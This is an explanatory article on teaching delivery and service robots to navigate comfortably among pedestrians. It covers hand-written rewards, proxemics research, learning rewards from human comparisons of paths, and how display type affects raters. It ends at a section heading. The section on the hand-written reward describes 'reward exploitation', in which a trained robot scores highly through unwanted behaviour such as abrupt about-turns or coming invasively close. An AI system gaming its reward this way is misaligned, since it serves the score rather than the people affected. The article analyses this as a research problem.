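# Learning robot behaviour from human preferences in shared spaces

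## Why comfort around robots is hard to write as a formula

Social robot navigation is the branch of robotics that deals with machines moving among people, such as delivery robots on pavements, guide robots in shopping centres, and mobility and cleaning machines in stations and airports. These machines have to reach their destinations without hitting anyone and in a way that the people around them find tolerable. Engineers can define a collision exactly but have had much less success defining "tolerable", so a growing line of research asks people which of two robot paths is better and uses software to infer a formula from their answers.

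A delivery robot is travelling along a pavement two metres wide. A man is walking ahead of it, more slowly, with his back to it. Two friends are coming the other way, side by side, talking. The robot can drop back and follow the man until the friends have gone by, squeeze past him along the wall, stop dead, or steer between the friends. It can do any of these without touching anyone if it gets the distances right.

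A robot's policy is the rule by which it picks its next movement from what it senses. In reinforcement learning, software finds that rule by trial and error. The robot, usually simulated, makes a movement, and a formula called the reward function scores each moment of its behaviour. The software then adjusts the policy towards whatever earned the highest total score. Chen, Liu and colleagues in Lausanne presented a typical system in *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018). At each step, their simulated robot chose among 80 movements, five speeds in each of 16 directions. It picked at random half the time early in training and a tenth of the time later, and otherwise took the movement with the highest estimated total. It started from 3,000 runs by an older collision-avoidance algorithm and then made 10,000 of its own, which took about ten hours on a desktop processor. The pedestrians were also simulated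 and no person judged the robot's behaviour, so anything it learned about people's comfort had to come from the reward function.

### The hand-written reward

The reward function in that system has four cases, and crowd-navigation research used it for years:

$$R = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{if } d < 0 \text{ (a collision)} \\ -0.1 + d/2 & \text{if } 0 \le d < 0.2 \\ 1 & \text{if the robot reaches its goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

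Here *d* is the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest person during the last time step. At 10 cm the robot loses 0.05, and from 20 cm outwards it loses nothing. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, so the 1 for arriving shrinks as the trip gets longer. This discount is the only incentive to hurry. Together with the penalties, it determines how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to give a pedestrian more space, but the formula doesn't state that trade-off explicitly.

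The formula goes back to a different Chen and Liu, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016) wanted two moving agents to get past each other when neither knows where the other is heading. Their objective was the shortest time to the goal without a collision, and it did not include comfort. The paper prints the second case as −0.1 − *d*/2, which would penalise a wider gap more than a narrow one. This is presumably a misprint, since they describe the term as a penalty for getting too close, and the Lausanne version has the plus sign. They also note that the two agents kept more than 0.4 m apart in one test run, although by the formula they ought to pass at around 0.2 m. The paper counts this as "too much slack".

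Later work reused both the method and its numbers. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has the same four cases with slightly different thresholds. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (December 2025) still uses them, and its second case is meant to encourage "comfortable navigation".

On the pavement, a robot that overtakes the man at full speed with 21 cm to spare receives no penalty. Waiting behind him would also avoid a penalty, but the robot would reach its goal later, so overtaking earns the higher total. If the robot cuts in to 10 cm, it loses 0.05 for every time step it spends there, so it loses less by passing faster. Only the nearest person counts, so the penalty for crowding all three pedestrians at once is no greater than for crowding one. The robot can also drive between the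 two friends without penalty as long as each has 20 cm. The simulated robot of Chen and colleagues reaches any speed and direction instantly, and no term in the formula depends on how abruptly it changes them, so a dead stop or an about-turn is not penalised either.

A distance-based reward can also omit the direction a person faces. *SocNavGym* (2023), a simulator for training robots that share space with people, includes maps of the discomfort values that an earlier reward of this kind assigns to the space around people. The values are the same in front of a person as behind, and they don't change when people nearby are talking to each other.

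Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, call the outcome reward exploitation, meaning that the robot earns a high score through behaviour that nobody wanted. Their examples are robots that keep turning 180 degrees to avoid collisions or come invasively close. They also had ten volunteers walk around a real robot running the Lausanne method with this reward. One said that it always stopped immediately, and that this made them "a little nervous and annoyed". The formula had no penalty for these stops, but it may not have been their only cause. To protect the hardware, the team had set the robot to halt whenever its policy called for a turn of more than 90 degrees, so some of the stops probably replaced 180-degree turns.

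### What proxemics can supply

The obvious way to fix the hand-written reward is to use better distances from proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another. The field began with the American anthropologist Edward Hall, whose book *The Hidden Dimension* divided the space around a person into four zones. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) gives these as intimate (up to 0.45 m), personal (to 1.2 m), social (to 3.6 m) and public (beyond 3.6 m). The reward's whole penalty band falls within the inner half of the intimate zone.

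Hall treated his distances as variable, depending on the relationship between two people, their mood and what they are doing. *Keeping social distance in a classroom while interacting via a telepresence robot* explains that people choose a distance spontaneously, following a norm they have absorbed from their society.

For robots, some of the most careful measurements come from Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*. They had 32 people walk down a makeshift corridor while Pepper, a humanoid robot, drove past in the opposite direction at distances of 50 to 130 cm, and after every pass they asked how comfortable it had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rose from 4.1 at 50 cm to 6.7 at 110 cm, with little change from about 90 cm on. They settled on this curve:

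$$C(d) = 1 + a_0\left(1 - e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

*C* is comfort and *d* is the passing distance. The constant *a*₀ reflects how much of the scale people use, and σ reflects how far away the robot has to be before comfort levels off. The curve has no step, so anyone who needs a threshold must pick a rating and read off the distance. Neggers and colleagues chose 6 out of 7, which they admit was arbitrary. That rating corresponds to 80 cm between the centres of robot and person, or about 36 cm between their edges. That is nearly twice the distance at which the hand-written penalty stops, and a little less than what the MIT group had dismissed as slack.

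The 36 cm figure does not generalize well, though. In a second experiment, with an industrial robot and usable data from 21 participants, comfort fell as the robot went faster. Overtaking also scored worse than meeting head-on, 4.55 against 5.51. Those averages exaggerate the difference a little, because only the two highest speeds included overtaking, but overtaking still scored worse at matched speeds. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a 2024 review, reports that people also dislike a robot that passes too slowly. In *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (2022), people found a robot passing behind them less comfortable than one passing in front, especially when it was a humanoid. The man on the pavement faces two of these sources of discomfort, because the robot is fast and comes up behind him.

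Wojcikiewicz and colleagues studied recordings of robots in public places rather than laboratory volunteers, who know that a robot is coming. They compared the room pedestrians left around the robot with the room they left around each other. In the recordings with the fastest robots, from a campus in Austin, Texas, people left about 23 cm more around the robot when there was space, and about 5 cm more in denser crowds. In Lausanne, the clearance grew by roughly 40 cm for each extra metre per second of robot speed, and by half that in the densest crowds. People left nearly the same room around a robot that mostly stood still as around each other. The robots also differed in looks and setting, so speed may not explain all of the variation in clearance. Clearance is also not the same as comfort, since a pedestrian who keeps well away from a robot may be uneasy or just careful.

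Pooling the experiments has not produced a number for comfortable distance either. Leichtmann and Nitsch tried in a meta-analysis whose data they published in 2020 (*How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*), but they found varied methods and many inconsistencies, according to *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction*. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 27 studies, possibly the same one, in which gender, the robot's broad type of appearance and who approached whom all had small or inconsistent effects. Yet the literature reviewed in *SensHRPS* (2025) reports that people keep more distance from taller and more human-like robots. So researchers do not agree on which factors matter, let alone by how much. The experiments also leave large gaps. Of the 39 from 2020 to 2025 that Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad (2026) reviewed in *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics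 for socially aware robot navigation*, 30 took place in laboratories and two outdoors. None treated culture as a variable, although Hall had stressed it.

Some researchers have written longer formulas. *Robot Navigation with Entity-Based Collision Avoidance using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets the collision penalty at 1.0 for an adult, 1.5 for a bicycle and 2.0 for a child, and gives each its own discomfort distance. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) builds Hall's zones into the reward. Each simulated person has a cost field made of four overlapping bell curves, centred at 0, 0.45, 1.0 and 2.6 m. The robot is rewarded when its movement lowers the cost around it and penalised when its movement raises it. The fields of two people standing close together add up, which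 discourages the robot from driving between them even though the model does not represent groups.

This is better than an abrupt cutoff at 0.2 m. It also needs twelve numbers for the zones, plus a weight for the whole term, and Hall supplies only some of them. Soualhi and colleagues kept the fields circular because circles worked better in their training, regardless of the experimental findings on robots behind people's backs. They tested only in simulation, where the social scores come from distances and smoothness of motion, so their results don't show whether a real pedestrian would notice the improvement.

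### From demonstrations to comparisons

People can follow a rule when they walk even if they cannot state it, so another approach is to infer the rule from their paths. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual procedure by starting with paths that people took and searching for a reward function that would make those paths good ones. Kretzschmar and colleagues (2016) applied it to robots among pedestrians in *Socially compliant mobile robot navigation via inverse reinforcement learning*. In the common "maximum entropy" form of the method, a researcher first lists some features of a path, such as how long it takes, how sharply it accelerates and how much room it leaves. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, *w*·*f*, and in this model the probability that a person chooses a path is proportional to exp(*w*·*f*). The software then adjusts the weights until the predicted paths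 have the same average feature values as the paths in the data.

So nobody has to guess the weights, but someone still has to think of the features, and any feature left off the list gets no weight. A year later, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) in the MIT group raised a different objection in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Feature values vary from person to person and even from one run to the next, they argued, so a robot that matches them often does badly in new situations. They stayed with reinforcement learning and built in social norms such as passing on the right, because they considered it easier to specify what a robot must not do than what it should do.

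Wang and colleagues add that good demonstrations are expensive and noisy, and tend to contain no failures. If no demonstrator ever bumps into anybody, the software cannot learn how bad a bump is, and the policy may account for comfort but not safety. The street recordings may pose another problem, because they show the distances people accept from each other. Pedestrians seem to want more distance from a moving robot, so a robot that perfectly copied a considerate walker might still come too close.

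A comparison query requires much less of a person, who only has to watch two segments, short stretches of recorded robot movement, and say which is better. Both segments can be bad, so failures are useful too. The person does not have to steer a robot well or name the features that matter. Someone who hates robots cutting between two companions can pick the other segment without putting the rule into words. Wang and colleagues, who believed they were the first to use this kind of learning for socially aware navigation, also cite evidence that people find relative judgements easier than scores. They still used demonstrations, driving the simulated robot through 500 runs by keyboard, but they pooled these with the robot's own explorations, so a clumsy demonstration could lose a comparison.

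### Four meanings of "what people want"

An answer to a comparison query records only that one person, on one occasion, picked the left segment or the right one, or called them equal. That person was usually watching the robot rather than standing in its path. The training software receives only this answer.

Comfort in the moment is what a person feels as the robot passes. Researchers measure it by asking people right afterwards, but the way they ask affects the answers. In a corridor experiment, Neggers and colleagues tested the same passing distances in increasing and decreasing order. People rated their comfort at 5.64 on average when the robot came closer with each pass, and at 6.19 when it moved further away. The researchers suspect that participants were comparing each pass with the one before. Observing how people move does not solve the problem either. In a second experiment, the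 team also tracked how far walkers stepped aside, and this was not significantly related to their comfort ratings.

People can also think an encounter over, and their later judgement may rest on things they could not have felt as the robot went by. In interviews that Wang and colleagues held after their trials, one participant preferred a robot because it had made its detour at the start instead of heading into the middle of the crowd, which is an opinion about the robot's plan. People may also come to disapprove of a robot that felt pleasant at the time. The man on the pavement may decide later that the robot that stopped for him blocked the way for everyone else.

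Consent to the robot's presence is separate from all of these. The volunteers in the corridor signed a form before they met the robot and received five euros, but the three people on the pavement had not agreed to anything. Any of them might feel at ease as the robot passes and still think it should not be there. That objection is a matter for permits and bans, and people cannot express it by choosing between two paths for the robot.

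## How comparisons between paths become a reward

In a comparison query, a rater makes one choice about several seconds of movement, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every time step, including steps no rater has watched. A reward model supplies these scores. It is a reward function learned from human judgements, usually a neural network. Engineers train it alongside the robot's policy, so raters' new answers change the robot's behaviour, which then gives raters new movements to compare.

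Later work followed the pattern of two papers from 2017. One of them, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), used Atari games and simulated robots. The software ran three processes at once. The first trained the policy to earn as much reward as possible from the current reward model. The second sent a person pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour to compare, and the third refitted the reward model to all the answers so far. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 answers performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The team also used 900 answers, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, although nobody had a formula for a backflip.

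Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied comparisons to driving. Their software generated new pairs of trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics, rather than picking clips from recordings. It chose each pair so that the answer would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible, and it found the desired reward faster than methods that did not generate their own questions.

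Social navigation took up the first approach in 2022 with FAPL (feedback-efficient active preference learning), the system that Wang and colleagues built.

### Recording the movement

An untrained robot moves at random, so a rater comparing two of its paths cannot teach it much. FAPL therefore collects more useful movements before raters make any comparisons. These include the 500 runs that the researchers drove by keyboard. For each step, the software stores the situation, the movement and the situation that followed, but no reward yet.

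The rest comes from 3,000 simulated episodes in which the robot earns reward for novelty. The software describes each situation as a list of numbers and finds the *k* most similar situations that the robot has already visited. The reward for reaching situation *s* is

$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log\left(1 + \text{average distance from } s \text{ to those } k \text{ neighbours}\right)$$

A robot with this reward keeps moving into arrangements of people and space it has not yet tried. The reward does not account for comfort, and some of the resulting behaviour is presumably very poor, which gives the raters failures to reject. The software excluded the first 1,000 episodes, when the behaviour was still incoherent, from the initial pool of questions.

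It then cut the recordings into segments of 35 steps, or about 15 seconds. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds. They had found that raters take a while to work out what is happening in a very short clip, and that longer clips are more informative per clip but less so per frame. A robot's encounter with three people on a pavement takes longer than two seconds, so navigation probably needs the longer segments. However, watching 1,500 pairs of 15-second segments at normal speed takes more than six hours, even if both segments in each pair play side by side.

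### From an answer to a score

Suppose one segment shows the delivery robot dropping back behind the man on the pavement and another shows it squeezing past him along the wall. The reward model scores each of the 35 steps in a segment and adds up the scores. Call the two totals *R*₁ and *R*₂. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns them into the probability that a rater prefers the first segment:

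$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If dropping back has a total of 2.0 and squeezing past has 1.0, the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and the probability that a person prefers dropping back is 7.39/10.11, or 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

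The software measures how badly a prediction missed with the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\left[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the rater picked the first segment, (0, 1) if the rater picked the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. With the totals above, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the rater prefers dropping back, and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the rater prefers the squeeze. The software fits the reward model by adjusting the network's weights to minimize the loss over all stored answers.

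A surprising answer changes the model more than an expected one. Each answer pushes the lead up or down with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the other answer, so the push is 0.27 upwards if the rater agrees with the model and 0.73 downwards if not. If 100 raters compare this pair and 73 prefer dropping back, the upward and downward pushes cancel and the lead stays at 1.0. The size of a learned reward therefore reflects how consistently people choose rather than how strongly they feel. A path's lead keeps growing if everyone slightly prefers it, but is zero if half the raters find the path frightening and the other half slightly prefer it.

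The FAPL paper gives a different formula, which is almost certainly a misprint. Its denominator is the exponential of the two segments' combined total, which would make the probabilities in the example 37% and 14%, and these do not add up to one. The same laboratory printed the standard form a year later.

A tie label pulls the two totals together, because its loss is lowest when they are equal (0.69, compared with 0.81 in the example). That is reasonable if the rater thinks the segments are equally good, but not if the rater cannot tell which is better. Christiano and colleagues gave people a separate option for clips they could not compare, and discarded those answers. *NaviSTAR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the later system from FAPL's laboratory, used the tie label both for segments judged equally good and for cases where the rater made no judgement.

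People also click the wrong button. In the plain formula, a wrong click on a pair with a lead of 10 adds 10 to the loss, as much as 32 ordinary agreements at 0.31 each, so a few such clicks could distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which caps any prediction at 95% and the loss from a wrong click at about 3. The FAPL formula does not allow for random answers.

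### One answer for thirty-five steps

The rater does not say which moment decided the comparison. Suppose a segment loses because the robot brakes hard once, though the rest is pleasant. Because the total is a plain sum, that answer pushes down the scores of all 35 steps equally. The software can learn that the braking caused the loss only from other comparisons, in which similar pleasant steps occur in segments that win. This takes many answers and a network that gives similar steps similar scores.

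The network can learn a preference only if its input contains the relevant facts. In FAPL, the input for each step includes the robot's position, heading, current velocity and destination, the position and heading of each person it has detected, and the velocity the robot chooses next. An abrupt stop appears as a large gap between the current velocity and the next, so the network can learn to penalise it, which the hand-written reward could not do.

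Wang and colleagues left the pedestrians' speed out of the reward model's input because a real robot cannot measure it precisely without expensive equipment. A rater watching a segment can see whether a person is walking towards the robot or standing still, and may well choose on that basis. At any single step, the reward model receives the same numbers for both. If raters object to the robot crossing in front of people who are walking but not people who are standing still, the network can only average the two judgements. The input also leaves out walls and kerbs.

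### Choosing what to ask

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) state in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that a comparison yields only one bit of information. Even if raters could also call a pair a tie, the 1,500 answers in FAPL would contain less than 300 bytes, and they have to train a network with at least 70,000 adjustable weights. With so little information per answer, the choice of which pairs to show raters matters a great deal.

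Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those for which the three models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. FAPL picks the pairs for which its reward model's predictions are least certain, meaning close to 50%.

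But a prediction of 50% can have two causes. The model may have too little data on what people think of robots that pass behind them, in which case the question is worth asking. Or the two segments may be practically the same, so the rater has to guess. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to move its arm, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would split the range in half, but nobody can tell these speeds apart.

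They found the same flaw in the method of Sadigh and colleagues, and proved that two identical trajectories are a perfect question by its standard. It had worked in practice because the search for the best question usually got stuck on a different, more useful one. Their remedy was to score a question by its expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

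*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and *w* is one candidate set of the rater's preferences. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the rater's answer. The second is the uncertainty the rater would have, averaged over the candidates. For two identical paths, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. If half the candidates imply a firm "left" and the other half a firm "right", the robot is just as unsure but the rater isn't, so the gain is one bit. People who tried both kinds of question found the high-gain ones easier to answer, in simulation and with a real robot arm.

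Neggers and colleagues found that comfort hardly changes once the robot passes at about 90 cm or more, so people comparing passes at 100 and 120 cm would often choose at random. A fitted reward model would predict something near 50% for that pair, and FAPL's rule would favour it. The rule corresponds to the first term alone, and the second can't be calculated from a single network.

Bıyık and colleagues also treat "about equal" as an answer in its own right. They add a smallest noticeable difference, δ, which a segment's lead has to overcome before the rater is likely to choose it:

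$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R_2 - R_1}}$$

If the two segments have totals of 2.0 and 1.0 and δ is 0.5, the rater has a 62% chance of preferring the first, an 18% chance of preferring the second, and a 20% chance of calling them equal. When δ is zero, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The method also subtracts a penalty for the rater's time and stops asking once no remaining question is worth that time. FAPL fixed the number of questions at 1,500 in advance.

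### Relabelling, retraining and asking again

FAPL trains its policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that reuses old experience. This saves simulation time, but the stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes. Suppose the robot squeezed past someone early in training, and the reward model scored the movement at 0.3. After several hundred more answers, the model scores the same movement at −0.4. If the old score stayed in storage, the policy would keep learning from it. So each time Wang and colleagues updated the reward model, they used it to rescore all the stored experience. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by using methods that learn from fresh experience.

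The policy then trains on the rescored experience and produces new movement, which also goes into storage, where new questions can use it. The FAPL team trained for 10,000 episodes in this way but does not say how it spread the 1,500 questions over the training.

The timing of the questions matters because a reward model is reliable only for the kind of behaviour that raters have seen. Christiano and colleagues tested asking all the questions at the start. In the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the ball went back and forth in the same pattern without end. The reward model had presumably learned from the early clips that missing the ball is bad, but little about winning. A navigation robot could get stuck in a similar way. At first it bumps into people, and it learns from the raters' answers not to. After that, raters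 need to judge whether it cuts in too sharply or waits too long, which they can do only if they see the newer behaviour. Christiano and colleagues still asked more often early on, and about half as often once training had run twice as long.

Pedestrians in the FAPL simulator react to each other but not to the robot, which is invisible to them. The researchers chose this so that the robot would not learn to force people out of its way. It also means that raters never saw a pedestrian step aside, hesitate or stop because of the robot, so they could not object to paths that would have these effects.

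### What later systems changed

*NaviSTAR* kept the training procedure but replaced the network that interprets the crowd with a transformer, which learns how much weight to give each part of its input. The transformer learns which people are relevant to each other and to the robot at a given moment, and which earlier moments help predict where people will go. More than ten people supplied 5,000 comparisons, but the paper does not make clear whether that total was for each model or for all of them together.

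The weighing of moments in *NaviSTAR* affects how the robot interprets a scene. It does not affect how the software interprets a rater's answer, because the formula for predicting preferences still adds up the scores of all steps equally. A reward model could instead give each step a weight of its own before adding:

$$R = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

If each moment's score is weighted before the scores are summed, a large weight on the moment when the robot brushes past someone could make that moment determine the comparison, as it may have done in the rater's mind. However, the weights are additional unknowns to learn from the same answers. Christiano and colleagues raised a simple version of this idea in a footnote, noting that the plain sum treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that software could try to infer how much people discount later events.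 In another footnote they suggested a network that reads the whole sequence, so that a step's score can depend on what came before. This would be needed to model someone who minds the third sudden stop more than the first.

Some methods leave out the reward model. Contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method described in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. For a robot in a shared space, this would remove one source of error, but engineers would lose the only component they could inspect to find out how much a metre of distance adds to the reward.

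### Do raters add up rewards?

All the formulas so far assume that a rater's choice depends on the total reward collected within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their example, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first segment has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely pick the second.

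They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best behaviour that was available. When each movement has a predictable result, the formula is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[R + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

*V*\* is the highest total that anyone could still earn from a given situation, and *R* is the reward collected during the segment. Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step until it reaches its goal, and two segments both start five steps away. The robot takes two steps towards the goal in the first segment and two steps away from it in the second. Both segments total −2, so Bradley–Terry predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. The first segment ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is 4. If people choose by regret instead, the same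 exponential formula predicts that 98% of them prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues tested the regret and summed-reward models on workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50 and each move cost a little. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model predicted these answers with a loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model with a loss of 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Roughly, the regret model gave the actual answers a probability of 57% and the summed-reward model gave them 54%. The regret model does better, but neither predicts people well. In a more direct test, the researchers looked at pairs with the same difference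 in summed reward and found that people still leaned towards the segment that ended in a better position.

Earlier results also fit this. In a racing game, Christiano and colleagues' contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, even before it earned a point. The participant in the FAPL trials who praised the robot for making its detour early was also judging where the path led.

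The regret model's practical advantage was largest when data were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, it produced a near-optimal policy more often than summed reward did. With about 180 or more, both always succeeded. These results somewhat overstate how well summed reward performs, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help it. Without that batch, it did worse than a van moving at random.

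In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues argue that a reward model trained in the usual way actually learns the advantage, which measures how good each movement was compared with the best alternative. If the model learned this perfectly, the best movement in any situation would score zero and every other movement less, so a robot that maximised the total would still behave as well as possible. But comparisons of equally long segments don't determine which score should be zero, and an advantage also depends on what else the robot could have done.

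The robot might pass the man with 15 cm to spare on two different pavements. On one, it could easily have given him more room, but on the other, a wall and a row of parked cars leave no better option. A rater who judges by regret will mark the robot down on the wide pavement but not on the narrow one. The reward model in FAPL has no walls or cars in its input, so it is trained on contradictory ratings of what looks like the same pass and learns a score somewhere in between. The robot may then pass too close where there is plenty of room. The rater's judgement of the robot's decision is also a poor measure of the man's comfort, because he is 15 cm from a moving machine in both cases.

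Luck raises a similar problem. Suppose the robot drives straight at the two friends and they jump apart in time. A rater who judges the outcome sees a quick trip without a collision, while one who judges the decision sees a reckless robot. Under the full regret model, people judge decisions, but Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either, and that training or the design of the questionnaire can influence which they judge.

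A weakness of the case for regret is that raters have to know what the best behaviour would have been. The grid was designed to make this hard, and regret still did better. But the workers had been taught the dollar value of every outcome, and nobody in the grid could feel uneasy. Outcomes on a pavement have no such set values, and raters may disagree about what the robot should have done. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people consider what could happen after a clip ends, but weaker evidence about how they would judge whether a robot behaves considerately.

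One remedy is to show people segments that start in the same situation and run to the end of the trip. Knox and colleagues show that the two models then give identical predictions, provided that movements have predictable results. For a delivery robot this means asking people to watch whole trips, which takes longer. Using the regret formula instead takes more computation, because *V*\* depends on the reward function that the software is still learning. Each change to the reward model changes the best possible behaviour, and the software would have to work it out again. Knox and colleagues got around this with an approximation and a reward that was a weighted sum of listed features, which means someone again has to think of the features. In 2025, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* still described summed reward as appealing, because it is simpler to learn and much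 research already builds on it.

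## How the way of asking changes the answer

The formulas for fitting a reward model treat the rater's answer the same way regardless of what the rater saw or how the question was worded. Knox and colleagues suspected that a questionnaire's design can influence what people judge. The display could matter too. A rater who sees the scene from above may think a robot's detour around a standing person wastes time, though that person may be glad of it.

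In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed the same people the same pairs of paths in three ways.

### The same paths on three displays

The team simulated a small wheeled robot crossing an open space with some boxes and one person standing still. They trained four policies to drive differently. The two paths in each pair came from two of these policies and had the same start, goal and obstacles. The team discarded paths that hit something or crossed themselves. Each of 31 participants judged 25 pairs on all three displays, which gave 2,325 answers.

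In virtual reality, participants wore a headset and saw the robot from where the simulated person stood. The first-person video played on a desktop screen and showed the scene from the same spot, with the camera turning to follow the robot. The top-down video showed the whole path, with a wooden mannequin representing the person. Participants always saw the two paths one after the other, and they could not replay them or call them equal. The order of the displays varied between participants.

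About 91% of participants ranked virtual reality first when asked which display they would want to use, and nobody ranked the first-person video first. Participants also felt more confident in their judgements with the headset than with either video. They found virtual reality more fun too, which de Heuvel and colleagues think may explain some of its popularity, so these ratings are weak evidence that virtual reality produces better answers.

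Answers in virtual reality matched those for the top-down video 69.2% of the time and those for the first-person video 68.6% of the time. Answers for the two videos matched each other 67.0% of the time. Random answers would match 50% of the time, so agreement was well above chance, but about three in ten answers changed between displays.

It is tempting to blame the displays for all of these changes. However, nobody judged the same pair twice on the same display, so the study cannot separate the effect of the display from ordinary inconsistency. Suppose a participant has a settled preference for every pair but answers against it 19% of the time, perhaps because the paths are hard to tell apart. Two answers match if both follow the preference or both go against it, which happens with probability

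$$0.81^2 + 0.19^2 = 0.69$$

This participant would produce the observed agreement even if the display had no effect. The pattern of agreement doesn't identify a cause either. Both videos were shown on a screen, and the first-person video had the same viewpoint as virtual reality, but neither pair matched noticeably better than the others.

When participants chose differently in virtual reality and on video, the path they chose on video tended to be shorter and straighter, and sometimes passed closer to the person. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern if they were equally common on every display, but they would if participants preferred paths well away from the person and made more mistakes on a screen. The team did not test these differences for statistical significance because they had not controlled how the two paths in a pair differed. Showing some pairs twice on the same display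 would have helped to show whether mistakes explain the pattern.

### Three displays, three robots

The researchers then trained a separate reward model on the answers from each display, and a policy on each reward model. The reward at each step combined the learned score with a hand-written one:

$$r = 0.2\,\hat r + 0.8\,r_{\text{core}}$$

The hand-written part, *r*<sub>core</sub>, has terms for reaching the goal, taking time, colliding, running out of time, driving in loops and moving jerkily. It has no term for distance from the person, so it penalises the robot for getting close only if they collide. The learned score, *r̂*, lies between −1 and 1 and has a weight of 0.2. It can add at most 0.2 per step, or about 10 over a typical trip of 50 steps, while the largest hand-written reward is worth 16 after weighting. The team chose the weight of 0.2 by trying values until training was stable.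 They also trained a fourth policy without human preferences.

These are the averages over 1,000 simulated trips:

| | Virtual reality | Top-down video | First-person video | No preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Trip time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Trips ending in a collision | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

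The robot trained on answers from virtual reality gave the person 8 cm more room than the robot without preference training, and took no longer. The robot trained on answers from top-down video gave the person 5 cm less room than the robot without preference training.

The paper overstates its results when it says that preference training improved "human-aware navigation". Two of the three preference-trained robots kept a greater distance, and two of the three collided slightly more often. The first-person robot had the fewest collisions, but its trips took over a second longer.

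The differences in distance are also fairly small. All four averages are above the roughly 90 cm at which comfort levelled off in the study by Neggers and colleagues, so a person might not notice whether a robot came within 1.20 m or 1.33 m. But some passes may have been much closer than the average. And since the paper reports only one policy per display, some of the differences may come from chance in training.

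A more serious limitation is that the person never moves. The robot cannot overtake anyone or make anyone hesitate, and the person cannot step out of its way. The study therefore includes no case like the man walking along the pavement with his back to the robot. The effect of the display might be larger or smaller when people are walking, and we cannot tell which from the 2,325 answers.

### Changing the question

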